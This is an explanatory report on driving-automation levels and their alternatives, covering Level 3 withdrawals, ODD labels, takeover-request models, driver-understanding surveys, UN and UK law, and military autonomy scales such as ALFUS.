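Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, Mercedes sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, at first for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version was limited to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jacobs reports that this version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.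 Auto.cz also reports that Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class at the start of 2026, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs.

Mercedes's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, told Road & Track later in the year that the company had been too early, but it still seems to plan a return to Level 3. Auto.cz points out that the company said early in the year that it was working on a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, that its head of driver assistance confirmed in June that it wasn't giving up on Level 3, and that Burzer also spoke of such a version in October. The chief executive, Ola Källenius, expected Level 3 to return in two to three years. Motor1's interpretation of Burzer's remark, that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go on to Level 4 some time after 2030, therefore seems too strong.

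Narrow conditions, cost and liability all played a part in these withdrawals, and they are hard to pull apart:

- **Narrow conditions reduced what the system was worth.** A driver who can look away only in slow traffic on a dry motorway gets little for the money. A Mercedes spokesman told The Verge that the company didn't want to offer a system without much benefit to customers.
- **Cost raised the price.** auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* lists lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), powerful computers and extensive testing. Mercedes also lost its American lidar supplier, Luminar, which had nothing to do with the ODD.
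- **Liability added to the cost.** The manufacturer is responsible while a Level 3 system is driving, so it has to do more testing and keep more records. With Level 2, responsibility stays with the driver.

Liability can also narrow the conditions, because a company that will have to pay for crashes has good reason to exclude rain, roadworks and high speeds. S&P Global gives this as the reason the German systems had such tight limits, and SAE notes that an ODD may reflect how a manufacturer manages risk as well as the limits of its technology.

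Comparing the old Level 3 systems with their Level 2 replacements can't show how much each factor mattered, because several things changed at once. The replacements are cheaper, work in more places and leave the driver responsible. They are also treated differently in law. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers advanced driver assistance, a carmaker can sell an approved Level 2 system in many countries without the national legal barriers that Level 3 systems face.

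The rise in Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h is the closest thing to a fair test of how much conditions matter. The conditions became wider while the level and the liability stayed the same, and Mercedes still withdrew the system. This could mean that conditions mattered less than cost, or equally that 95 km/h was still too slow for a motorway where other cars were doing 130. According to auto motor und sport, the old hardware lacked the computing power to go even 5 km/h faster, so widening the conditions further would have required new equipment and more expense. The planned 130 km/h version would be a better test if it doesn't cost much more.

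Few people wanted these systems, most likely because they worked only in narrow conditions, and the systems were probably too expensive for the companies to keep selling to so few buyers. Much of that cost came from liability, which is the only one of these factors that the level explains by itself.

### Putting the conditions back

Standards bodies have written detailed schemes for describing an ODD. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization followed with ISO 34503 in 2023. ISO 34503 sorts conditions under three headings: scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Each heading has several layers of finer categories, which an engineer can use to list the exact conditions in which a feature should work. A safety assessor can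 then check the tests against that list.

ISO 34503 also defines the ODD a little more strictly than SAE J3016. SAE defines it as the set of conditions that a feature is designed for. ISO, as Betz and colleagues quote it, defines it as the conditions in which the system can perform the driving task "safely". A developer could satisfy SAE's definition by stating an intention, but would seem to need evidence to satisfy ISO's.

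Betz and colleagues consider these standards essential for specifying and approving a system but too detailed for comparing one with another. Their own taxonomy is a compromise. They started from the ISO categories and kept those that depend strongly on the use case or make a large difference to the technology. The result is a label with the SAE level at the front, the conditions in the middle and a readiness score at the end. They label the Mercedes system, in its 60 km/h form, like this:

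`3 | DE US | * | H | LD | v3 | vehicle ahead, no glare | ADRL9`

| Part of the label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | SAE Level 3, so a person must be ready to take over |
| DE US | Approved in Germany and the United States |
| * | Any road users, in mixed traffic |
| H | Highways, without construction sites |
| LD | Daylight and dry roads only |
| v3 | Below 60 km/h |
| vehicle ahead, no glare | Needs a vehicle in front and no dazzling light |
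| ADRL9 | In commercial use |

The requirement for a vehicle in front came from the researchers' own test drive. Their label for Waymo's service in San Francisco also ends in ADRL9 but has 4 for the level, H+U for highways and city streets, and NR for night driving and rain. A reader who knows the code can see that the two systems do different jobs. The invented shuttle and robotaxi would be just as easy to tell apart. The shuttle's label would be `4 | * | A | S | LD | v2 | fixed loop`, where A means automated traffic only and S means a special road, and the robotaxi's would be `4 | * | * | U | NR | v3 | one city`.

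The readiness score adapts NASA's nine-step scale for judging how mature a technology is. A system at step 6 has been demonstrated in a real vehicle with a safety driver, one at step 8 has official approval, and one at step 9 is in commercial use without a safety driver. The score fills a gap in the SAE scheme, where a prototype with a test driver and a finished robotaxi are both Level 4.

All this detail makes the scheme much more complicated than SAE's six levels, which people already misread. Betz and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 to 4. Those three levels, combined with three classes of road user, six types of road, twelve combinations of light, road surface and fog, and six speed settings, give 3,888 possible labels. Adding the country, the readiness score or special requirements, or combining two types of road, would give even more.

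Like any summary, the labels also lose information. One speed band covers everything from 60 to 130 km/h, so the later German version of Drive Pilot, which had a limit of 95 km/h, would share a band with a system fast enough for motorway traffic. The American version's limit of 64 km/h is slightly above the band on its label. Betz and colleagues leave out temperature, although BMW's system stopped working below 3°C and their own test found that the Mercedes system handed back control in the cold. Their example label for a driverless truck omits the field for special requirements, even though the truck runs only between selected hubs in the southern United States. They admit that experts might classify the same system differently, and they had not yet tested whether the labels help anyone.

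Other schemes are easier to follow. Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Betz and colleagues, split Level 4 into five sub-levels by type of road, from 4-A for a dedicated guideway to 4-E for a "disorganized area". The extra letter would distinguish the airport shuttle from the robotaxi, but it wouldn't cover rain or darkness. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposes describing cars by whether the driver's eyes and hands are free, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Drivers would probably understand this better than the SAE numbers, but it leaves out the ODD. Some designers of military scales instead gave the environment its own axis.

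For a buyer or a journalist, the best substitute for a code may be a description in ordinary words, such as "Level 3, on dry German motorways in daylight, up to 60 km/h, behind another vehicle." It gives most of the information in the Mercedes label, and readers can understand it without a key. But it is harder to sort in a database or write into a regulation than a number, so engineers and lawmakers will probably need the longer schemes as well.

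## What a driving level tells drivers and lawmakers about responsibility

A driver who switches on a Level 2 or Level 3 feature needs to know what they still have to do. The SAE levels should make this clear, since they grade how the human and the system share the driving, but many drivers don't understand them. Most of the laws considered below also set out people's duties without using the levels.

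### Supervising and standing by

At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat remains the driver at all times. Under SAE's 2016 list of duties, reproduced in slides from the University of Tsukuba (2016), the driver does whatever part of the driving the system doesn't do, supervises the system and intervenes to keep the car safe, decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off, and takes over completely and at once whenever necessary. Deciding when to switch it on means judging whether the road and weather suit it, so the driver has to know something about the system's operational design domain (ODD) as well as their own role.

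Shi, a researcher at the German institute BASt, says that in the legal tradition behind this, the driver is in charge whether assistance is on or off, and the system only helps. SAE largely adopted BASt's levels.

A Level 3 user can read or watch a film until the system signals them to take over. This role is less work than supervising but can be harder to do well, because someone who looks up from a film has to work out in a few seconds what the traffic is doing. If that takes ten seconds, the car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The user's duty is the same at both speeds, but at the higher speed the system has to detect a problem from more than twice as far away.

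### When nobody answers the request

A driver asked to take over might not respond in time. They may have fallen asleep, or they may look up, fail to understand what is happening and hesitate. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use driving taxonomies, cites Inagaki and Sheridan among the critics who find the Level 3 definition inadequate on this point. Sheridan helped to create the ten-level scale, and he and Inagaki used it to compare ways of asking a driver to take over.

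They weigh three outcomes. The benefit is *a* when the person takes over successfully and *b* when the system brings the car to a safe stop itself. The loss is *c* when the system switches off and nobody is driving. The person takes over with probability *p*. In one design, the person can also refuse, with probability *v*. The last column uses the invented values *a* = 10, *b* = 6, *c* = 100, *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.04.

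| Request | If the person doesn't take over | Expected value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over within T seconds" | The system switches off at the deadline | *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*) | −1.0 |
| The same, but the person can refuse | After a refusal the system stops the car; after silence it switches off | *ap* + *bv* − *c*(1 − *p* − *v*) | 3.2 |
| The same, but the system lets go only once the person is driving | The system keeps control and tries to stop safely | *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) | 9.6 |

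Asking the person to take over at once does worst, because fewer people manage it and those who do drive badly at first. In the best design, the system keeps control until the person is driving, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. This design beats the simple deadline by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever some people fail to respond and an attempted stop is better than a car with no driver.

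The 2016 edition of J3016 assumed the simple deadline. The better design fit neither Level 3, where the person performs the fallback, nor Level 4, where the system can't depend on anyone being ready to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a level was missing. SAE had described a very similar level in 2014, called "high automation", in which the system asks the driver to take over but can stop the car if the driver doesn't. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either restoring that level or rewriting Level 3 to require the system to act when the driver fails to.

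They also considered braking gently while the request is sounding, which gives the person more time. If this raised *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 in the example, the simple deadline would gain 5.5 points and the best design only 0.2. If the system were better than the person in an emergency, so that *b* was larger than *a*, braking could make the best design slightly worse, because it would encourage the person to take over when the system would do better.

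The mathematics is sound, but its results follow almost directly from its assumptions. One questionable assumption is that people respond equally often whichever design they have. Someone who knows the car will stop by itself may not hurry to stop watching the film. But this effect would have to be large to change the result. If 99% of people respond to the simple deadline, which is then worth 8.9, the response rate under the best design would have to fall below about 73% for the simple deadline to be better.

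Inagaki and Sheridan found a real gap in the definition, but a definition only sets a minimum, and regulators have closed much of the gap for the cars people can buy. The current J3016 allows a Level 3 feature to stop the car when nobody responds, and UN Regulation 157 and the Chinese standard both require the system to act in that case.

The risk also depends on where the car is driving, so two Level 3 features with identical takeover requests can carry quite different risks. A safe stop reduces risk much more on a motorway with a clear hard shoulder than in a tunnel, and a car that nobody controls does more damage at 130 km/h than in a traffic jam.

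### Attention and "Level 2+"

Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, is more worried about drivers who are supposed to be watching the whole time. Once a car steers itself, he argues, the driver's attention drifts, and it drifts further as the system improves, because drivers stop expecting mistakes when they come every few months instead of every few minutes. "People just suck at paying attention to boring tasks", he writes, and blaming drivers after a crash doesn't prevent the next one.

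Koopman adds that supervising is a different skill from driving. Suppose a fire engine has stopped on the motorway ahead. A driver in control brakes, but a supervising driver has to guess whether the car has detected it and decide how long to wait before concluding that it hasn't. Supervising a turn across oncoming traffic is worse, because the first sign of a mistake may be the car pulling out.

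He illustrates the trade-off between reliability and attention with a conceptual graph, not measurements, so we can't tell from it how quickly attention falls or at what point a more reliable system becomes more dangerous overall. In a 2022 essay, he says there is no credible evidence that Level 2 systems make cars safer, and that public data can't settle the matter because American regulators collect crash reports but not the miles driven. The same gap makes it hard to prove that the systems make driving more dangerous. His account of human attention is still persuasive, and agrees with what Canellas and Haga say about people left to monitor automation.

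"Level 2+" is a marketing term for Level 2 systems that do more than keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, or that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. J3016 doesn't include the term, because the plus doesn't change anyone's role. The driver must supervise an elaborate Level 2 system in the same way as a simple one. Kim and colleagues point out that the plus suggests something close to Level 3, and reproduce promotional pages from the suppliers ZF and Mobileye that use the term. A buyer could easily conclude that a better system needs less supervision.

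Koopman wants to keep the term "Level 2+" but give it nearly the opposite meaning. He would define it as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at intersections or take motorway exits and entrances. Changing lanes on the same road would remain Level 2. He wants lawmakers to regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3. He thinks the car, not the driver, should keep things safe until the driver has had time to re-engage, which might take 10 or 30 seconds, or longer.

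His boundary depends on where the car goes and what it does there, which puts some of the operating environment back into the level. The test is crude, since a quiet village junction may be easier than a crowded motorway in fog. But it would cover the systems that worry him most, and a legislator could write it in one sentence.

Koopman sets three conditions for Level 3. The system must be fully responsible for safety whenever it is on, recognise almost without fail when it needs help, and keep the car reasonably safe until the person responds. He warns that without these conditions the driver becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the automation fails. He admits that a system meeting all three would arguably be a modest Level 4, so his position is close to Inagaki and Sheridan's.

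### What drivers understand

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT, 2019) put the SAE levels among terms "intended for a technical audience" that many people don't understand well. In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested drivers' understanding with an online survey of 292 Americans in July 2018. The respondents' average age was a little over 60. The researchers showed 111 of them the SAE names and definitions and the other 181 a plainer set. For each type of automation, respondents chose which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank.

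| SAE name | Plainer name | Plainer name's score out of 4 | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | 3.05 | SAE |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | 3.52 | Plainer |
| Partial driving automation (2) | Supervised driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| Conditional driving automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | 2.53 | Plainer |
| High driving automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | SAE |
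| Full driving automation (5) | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

The overall average was 2.77, only a little better than the score of about 2 that someone would get by ticking boxes at random. Respondents did best at the two ends of the scale. Plainer wording didn't reliably help, even though Seppelt and colleagues chose the best-scoring of three versions of each plainer name for the comparison.

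The survey has some limits as a test of the SAE levels. The names and definitions changed together, so the survey can't separate their effects. The questions also used the names of the levels without the numbers. The Level 3 row compares two different things, because the plainer definition describes a test car with a professional supervisor.

The score of 1.62 for "conditional self-driving" is worse than guessing. The definition describes a car that does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on motorways, so the marking presumably treated "none of the above" as correct. But a respondent who pictured a whole journey, including the streets at each end, could sensibly have ticked steering and braking. If some did, the low score may partly reflect confusion about the conditions in which the car drives itself, known as the operational design domain (ODD), rather than about who drives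 in those conditions.

In a smaller study, *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and two other researchers asked 13 Tesla owners around Boston in 2016 how they used Autopilot. Seven said they often used it in rain or snow, which the manual warned could impair it, and only six had learned about the system from the manual. The seven may not have known about the warning, or may have ignored it. Either way, a driver could understand that Level 2 requires supervision and still use the system in the wrong weather. The speeds at which the features worked had also changed between two versions of the software, so even an owner who had read the manual carefully could soon have outdated information.

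Product names can also confuse people. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked a representative sample of 2,005 drivers what they thought was safe to do while each of five Level 2 systems was on. Czupi and Shi of BASt cite the survey as evidence that a system's name affects what people believe it can do. AutoInc.'s *AAA Cautions Consumers* describes an experiment in which everyone drove the same vehicle. Half the participants were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that stressed its abilities. The others were told that it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterwards, sometimes too confident. In that group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Because the training also differed, the name may explain only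 part of the effect.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tried to use the car's display to help users understand what the system required of them. They showed videos of seven systems to 37 BASt employees who worked outside its automotive engineering division. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and for most systems a short reminder, such as one saying that they could disengage but had to remain available. The other group saw names like "Ultimate Pilot" and no reminders.

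| Correct answers | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | 73% | 50% |
| Who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| What the person may do | 68% | 51% |
| Put all the names in order of automation | 6 of 19 people | 0 of 18 people |

The help was especially useful for the hands-off Level 2 system, where people find it odd that they can let go of the wheel and still be driving. The groups did not differ clearly on which activities were allowed, such as taking a nap. The people with the marketing-style names got about half the answers wrong, even though everyone had read BASt's explanation of driving roles only minutes earlier.

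Koopman says that education almost never changes drivers' behaviour. Czupi and Shi's results are consistent with this, because they measured understanding at a computer, and a driver who knows the rules may still stop watching the road after an hour. But the results suggest that some of the misunderstanding is avoidable.

Kim and colleagues report that 92% of European consumers thought many brands were already selling self-driving cars, when nobody in Europe could yet buy a car with a Level 3 system. They take the figure from a 2021 paper whose lead author, Harms, is also their co-author. The figure is hard to interpret because they don't give the sample size or the wording of the question. "European consumers" is also too broad, since the 2021 paper's title refers to four European countries.

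The wording could matter a great deal because "self-driving" is not an SAE category. A respondent who uses the term for a car that steers itself on the motorway would have been right to say that such cars were on sale. Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) makes a similar complaint about an American survey that asked drivers to tell self-driving vehicles from driver assistance. The 92% figure is good evidence that the public and engineers use the word differently, but weaker evidence that nine in ten people would take their eyes off the road.

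### Seven experts and some owner's manuals

Kim and colleagues also asked who uses the SAE levels and for what. They held a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven volunteers from universities, research institutes, a vehicle authority, a think tank, carmakers and suppliers. The volunteers lived in Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the United Kingdom. They split into groups representing drivers, technology professionals and policymakers, wrote down how each would use a taxonomy, and then discussed what should distinguish its categories. One researcher sorted the notes into themes, and then the whole team revised the themes.

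According to the workshop, drivers hear about the levels in the news and in showrooms, where a salesperson may use them to make a car sound advanced. Engineers use them at the start of a project to describe roughly what kind of car they want, then switch to specific features. Policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public but write rules about particular features and requirements.

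In addition to the workshop, the researchers looked at media, websites and owner's manuals. Carmakers promoted their systems' levels in press releases and advertising but left them out of the manuals for the Level 2 systems the researchers checked, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. The manuals used the makers' own product names, so an owner who saw "Level 2" in an advertisement couldn't look it up in the manual. Kim and colleagues suggest that carmakers may omit the levels because a manual is essentially a legal document.

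The workshop is very weak evidence of how common any of these views are. The participants were volunteers, and the "driver" group consisted of experts imagining what drivers want. Even if the seven had been a random sample of European specialists and had all agreed on something, about 40% of their colleagues could still disagree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not generalise, and say the documents are illustrations rather than a representative survey. A workshop like this is useful for collecting ideas, and others can easily check its claims about manuals.

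Their main proposal is a new taxonomy that would describe the system's capabilities and ODD separately from the human's role and responsibilities, instead of combining them in one number. It would also have two layers, much as biology has everyday terms like "small cats" for the public and species names for zoologists. Experts would use the detailed version, and the public would see a few modes without numbers, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation.

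Separating conditions from roles would answer the criticism that the level hides the environment. The public modes are less convincing because "unsupervised automation" seems to cover both a Level 3 user, who has to respond to a request to take over, and a Level 4 passenger, who can sleep. These are the people who most need to know which role they have.

### Schemes built on the person's role

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, took a simpler approach in 2019 by sorting driving into assisted, automated and autonomous modes. BASt adopted the same three modes for its public information and gave the person a different title in each. Seppelt and colleagues went further and suggested telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

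| Mode | SAE levels | The person is | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 1 and 2 | A driver | Watch the road and correct the system |
| Automated | 3 | A user | Stay available and take over on request |
| Autonomous | 4 and 5 | A passenger | Nothing, and may sleep |

The BASt scheme puts its boundaries where the person's duty changes. Drivers don't have to care whether a system controls speed alone or speed and steering together, because they have to watch the road in both cases. The driving-or-riding version is even easier to remember, but it doesn't fit Level 3 well, where someone is riding until the system asks them to drive.

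Mobileye divides Level 2 into "eyes on, hands on" and "eyes on, hands off", which separates out the hands-off systems that Czupi and Shi found people confused about. Drivers can also follow "eyes on, hands off" as an instruction without looking up what it means. "Eyes off" is less complete, because a Level 3 user still has to respond to a request to take over driving.

None of these schemes gives the conditions of use. The fenced shuttle and the city robotaxi are both "autonomous", and neither has a driver. That description may be enough for passengers, who have nothing to do in either vehicle, but a regulator deciding where the vehicles may go also needs to know the conditions of use.

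### Where the law puts the duty

Chinese authorities use the levels to decide which rules apply to a vehicle. UN and British rules mostly rely on their own legal categories instead.

| Rules | Source of the person's duty | How the conditions come in |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | A legal category, driver control assistance | The maker describes the system's limits, and the driver still supervises |
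| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A legal role, such as "user-in-charge" | The authorisation specifies where and when a feature may drive itself |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | The role that the approved feature gives its user | The maker defines the ODD and has to show that the system is safe in it |

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that provide sustained help with steering and speed together. In SAE terms they are Level 2, but the driver's duty to keep watching comes from the regulation's own definition of driver control assistance. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and give warnings if not, and the manufacturer's information must not mislead customers about what the system can do. The category can include hands-off driving and lane changes that the system starts itself, so drivers have the same basic duty to keep watching across a wide range of products.

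IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026) reports that the Netherlands has become the first European country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on public roads. Only the word "Supervised" in the name indicates that the driver must supervise the feature. The article nevertheless goes on to a survey about self-driving cars, in which 61% of 1,038 Dutch drivers said they would not currently want to use one.

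The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE levels. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test. Its maker must have designed a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails the test, however capable it is, because somebody has to monitor it.

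Some authorised features need a person in the vehicle who can take control, known as the "user-in-charge" while the feature is driving. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but keeps other duties, such as making sure it is insured. If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", they have a set period to take over, and their immunity can end when that period does. The company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself.

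The test separates responsibility from the technical label. A motorway feature could be Level 3 or Level 4 and still have a user-in-charge, whose legal position would come from the authorisation. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that a vehicle be able to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on if the user-in-charge failed to respond. This recommendation directly addresses Inagaki and Sheridan's objection. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle drives itself. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

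**The UN rules on automated driving systems** are broader than UN Regulation 157, which covers only automated lane keeping. Koopman notes with approval that Regulation 157 doesn't mention SAE levels. A UN working party was due to finish the new text in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it that June. The drafters planned two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

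Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in the conditions it was designed for. Inspectors also examine how the company manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and receive reports once it is in use. A shuttle in a fenced lane and a robotaxi in city traffic would go through the same procedure but need very different evidence. A person's duties would also depend on the feature, since one system may need a user who can take over and another may carry only passengers.

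## How military scales grade unmanned vehicles

The US Air Force was grading drones by 2002, twelve years before SAE published its first driving levels. The environment is a harder problem for armed forces than for carmakers because an enemy may dig ditches in front of a military robot, jam its radio or shoot at it. The Air Force and the Pentagon nevertheless published scales that give a vehicle a single number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to score the mission and the environment as well.

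### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory described its Autonomous Control Levels in a 2002 workshop paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The scale runs from 0, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, for a fully autonomous one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, the laboratory team explained that it borrowed its measures from researchers who study human performance because it was writing software to replace a pilot's decisions. The team pointed to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that Air Force officers already knew.

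Suppose a drone's oil pressure drops during a patrol. A person or a machine has to detect the drop, work out that the engine won't last the flight, choose to turn back, and turn the drone. If the drone is remotely piloted, the pilot works out the problem, chooses to turn back, and usually makes the turn as well. These steps closely resemble the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed two years earlier.

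The upper half of the Air Force scale mostly measures how well a drone works with other aircraft and understands the battle as a whole. A drone's rating therefore depends on the range of work it can do as well as how little help it needs. A survey drone that flies alone for a week without help would still rank well below the top.

Clough also separated autonomy from intelligence. A vehicle can have a lot of one and little of the other. A drone that circles a fixed point all day needs no operator and hardly any intelligence, while one with excellent planning software may have to wait for a person to approve every plan. An air force short of pilots would get more relief from the simpler drone. Neither autonomy nor intelligence describes the conditions a vehicle operates in, which also affect how hard its decisions are. Turning back with a failing engine is a much easier decision over an empty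 desert than over a city at night.

### The Pentagon's four levels

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* described the unmanned systems of its day as needing a high degree of human interaction. It included a shorter scale:

| Level | How people and the vehicle share the work |
|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | The operator makes all the decisions |
| 2. Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions that the operator switches on and off |
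| 3. Human supervised | Either can start an action, but the vehicle only within its assigned tasks |
| 4. Fully autonomous | People set goals and the vehicle turns them into tasks |

The fourth level is less extreme than the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the human has no part. At the fourth level, people still choose the goals and can step in during an emergency, though perhaps after a delay. The length of that delay depends heavily on the setting, and so does the risk it creates. A supply truck that loses contact for a minute can usually wait if it is on an empty track, but in a crowded market it may hit somebody before contact returns.

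Pentagon planners also aimed for more autonomy. *Autonomy S&T Priority Steering Council* (Junker, 2011), a June 2011 briefing to senior research officials, described two relationships between people and machines. In one, the machine supports a person, and the aim is to reduce human control to defining the mission. In the other, people support the machine, as a drone's crew does, and the aim is to need as few of them as possible, with zero as the optimum. Zero makes sense as a staffing goal because crews are expensive, but it doesn't measure how much oversight a mission needs.

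Junker's chart has an axis for complexity, but it combines the environment, context, mission and system. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) describes a later roadmap that starts with aids such as collision avoidance, moves on to "robotic wingmen" that accompany piloted aircraft, and ends with nearly autonomous systems in contested environments, where an enemy is trying to stop them. Autonomy and difficulty rise together along this path, but in practice they can vary separately. For example, a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot may work in a much harsher environment than a nearly autonomous robot that patrols a warehouse.

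In 2012, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to give up levels altogether. NIST had already spent several years trying to improve them.

### Adding the mission and the environment

NIST began the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) project in 2003 with people from more than 20 government organisations. The group had held 17 workshops by the end of 2007, when Huang, Messina and Albus published its models in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). The framework covers ground vehicles, aircraft, boats, submarines and some stationary systems, but not missiles or artillery.

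Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to achieve its assigned goals. They argue that people usually judge autonomy only by how much a human has to intervene. They illustrate the problem with a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but which nobody would call highly autonomous for that reason.

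The group's solution was "contextual autonomous capability", which describes a system by the missions it can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how far it can do so without people. Each of the three has its own axis, and the group suggests scores from 0 to 10. The group originally called the whole idea "levels of autonomy" but later kept that phrase for the human-independence axis alone, with the other two axes supplying the context.

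| Axis | Examples of what evaluators measure |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and vehicles, teamwork, precision, ability to plan and replan |
| Environmental complexity | Terrain, obstacles, weather, jamming, speed of change |
| Human independence | Share of mission time spent intervening, share of the plan that people write, operator workload |

Evaluators also judge human independence by the kind of order a person gives. An operator who assigns a mission leaves far more to the machine than one who chooses the route, and one who controls individual motors leaves almost nothing. The group considered using Sheridan and his colleagues' work on levels as a measure here, which would have made the ten-level scale one part of the human independence axis.

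Measuring the environment was harder. One idea was to compare all the moves a robot could make with those that would serve its task:

*environmental complexity = possible moves ÷ correct moves*

Suppose a robot can go in eight directions. In an open field where all eight are fine, the score is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. If rubble blocks all but one, the score is 8 ÷ 1 = 8, and if everything is blocked, it is infinite. But the formula gives a railway and a tunnel through rubble the same score of 1, because the only available direction is also the right one. Huang and colleagues therefore add a grade for how difficult the correct move is, from open ground to a gap too small for the vehicle.

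Under one suggested definition, a bridge is "highly restrictive" if it is only 5% wider than the vehicle. A bridge 1.05 metres wide would be highly restrictive for a robot 1 metre wide, while a robot half that width would have plenty of room. The environment score therefore depends partly on the robot. This is reasonable when a commander is choosing a robot for a particular street, but it makes the score a poor description of the street.

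The group had also tried to list every environmental factor that could matter, under headings such as weather, rural and urban surroundings, and electronic interference. Enemy fire and decoys were listed under "operational environment". These lists resemble the later standards for describing a car's operational design domain (ODD), but the ALFUS score is also meant to measure how hard a place is to operate in. Even soil type was difficult to score, because a light vehicle may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes it almost impassable.

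### From tasks to scores

An evaluator first chooses the measures that apply and breaks the mission into tasks, subtasks and basic skills. The evaluator then scores each of the smallest tasks on each measure and averages the scores level by level until the whole mission has one score on each axis.

A weight decides how much each measure counts. The group had no guidelines for choosing weights, so for the time being it allowed only 1 for a relevant measure and 0 for an irrelevant one. All tasks had a weight of 1. But its illustration of a planned software tool doesn't follow this rule. In a route-reconnaissance mission, the subtask of moving to a standoff position scores 6 on one measure and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2:

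*(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8*

A normal weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With the published arithmetic, two scores of 10 would average 11, which is off the scale. This is a small, easily fixed mistake in a draft tool, but it suggests that the scoring had not been used much.

Averaging can also hide the part of a mission that matters most. If a robot crosses nine easy stretches of ground that score 2 and one collapsed bridge that scores 9, the average is only 2.7, although the robot still has to cross the bridge. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem and say that a minimum or maximum may sometimes work better than an average. They give the example of a robot with weak perception, which can't perform complex tactical behaviour however good its tactical software is.

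### One robot in two places

In an invented example, a tracked robot carries medical supplies to soldiers a kilometre away. The first trip is along a cleared road with good radio and satellite signals. The second is through a street full of rubble while an enemy jams both signals. The operator can no longer control the robot by radio, so they walk behind it and control it by cable.

On the road, the trip takes 20 minutes and the operator intervenes for 3 of them, or 15% of the time. In the rubble, it takes an hour and the operator intervenes for 45 minutes, or 75% of the time. The ALFUS reference table associates interaction of 6% to 35% with high independence and 66% to 95% with low independence. The scores below for intervention time follow that table, and the other scores are made up. Every measure has a weight of 1.

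| Measure | Cleared road | Rubble and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 1 | 8 |
| Moving obstacles | 4 | 4 |
| Radio and navigation signals | 1 | 9 |
| **Environmental complexity (average)** | **2** | **7** |
| Intervention time | 8 | 2 |
| Share of the plan made by the robot | 7 | 3 |
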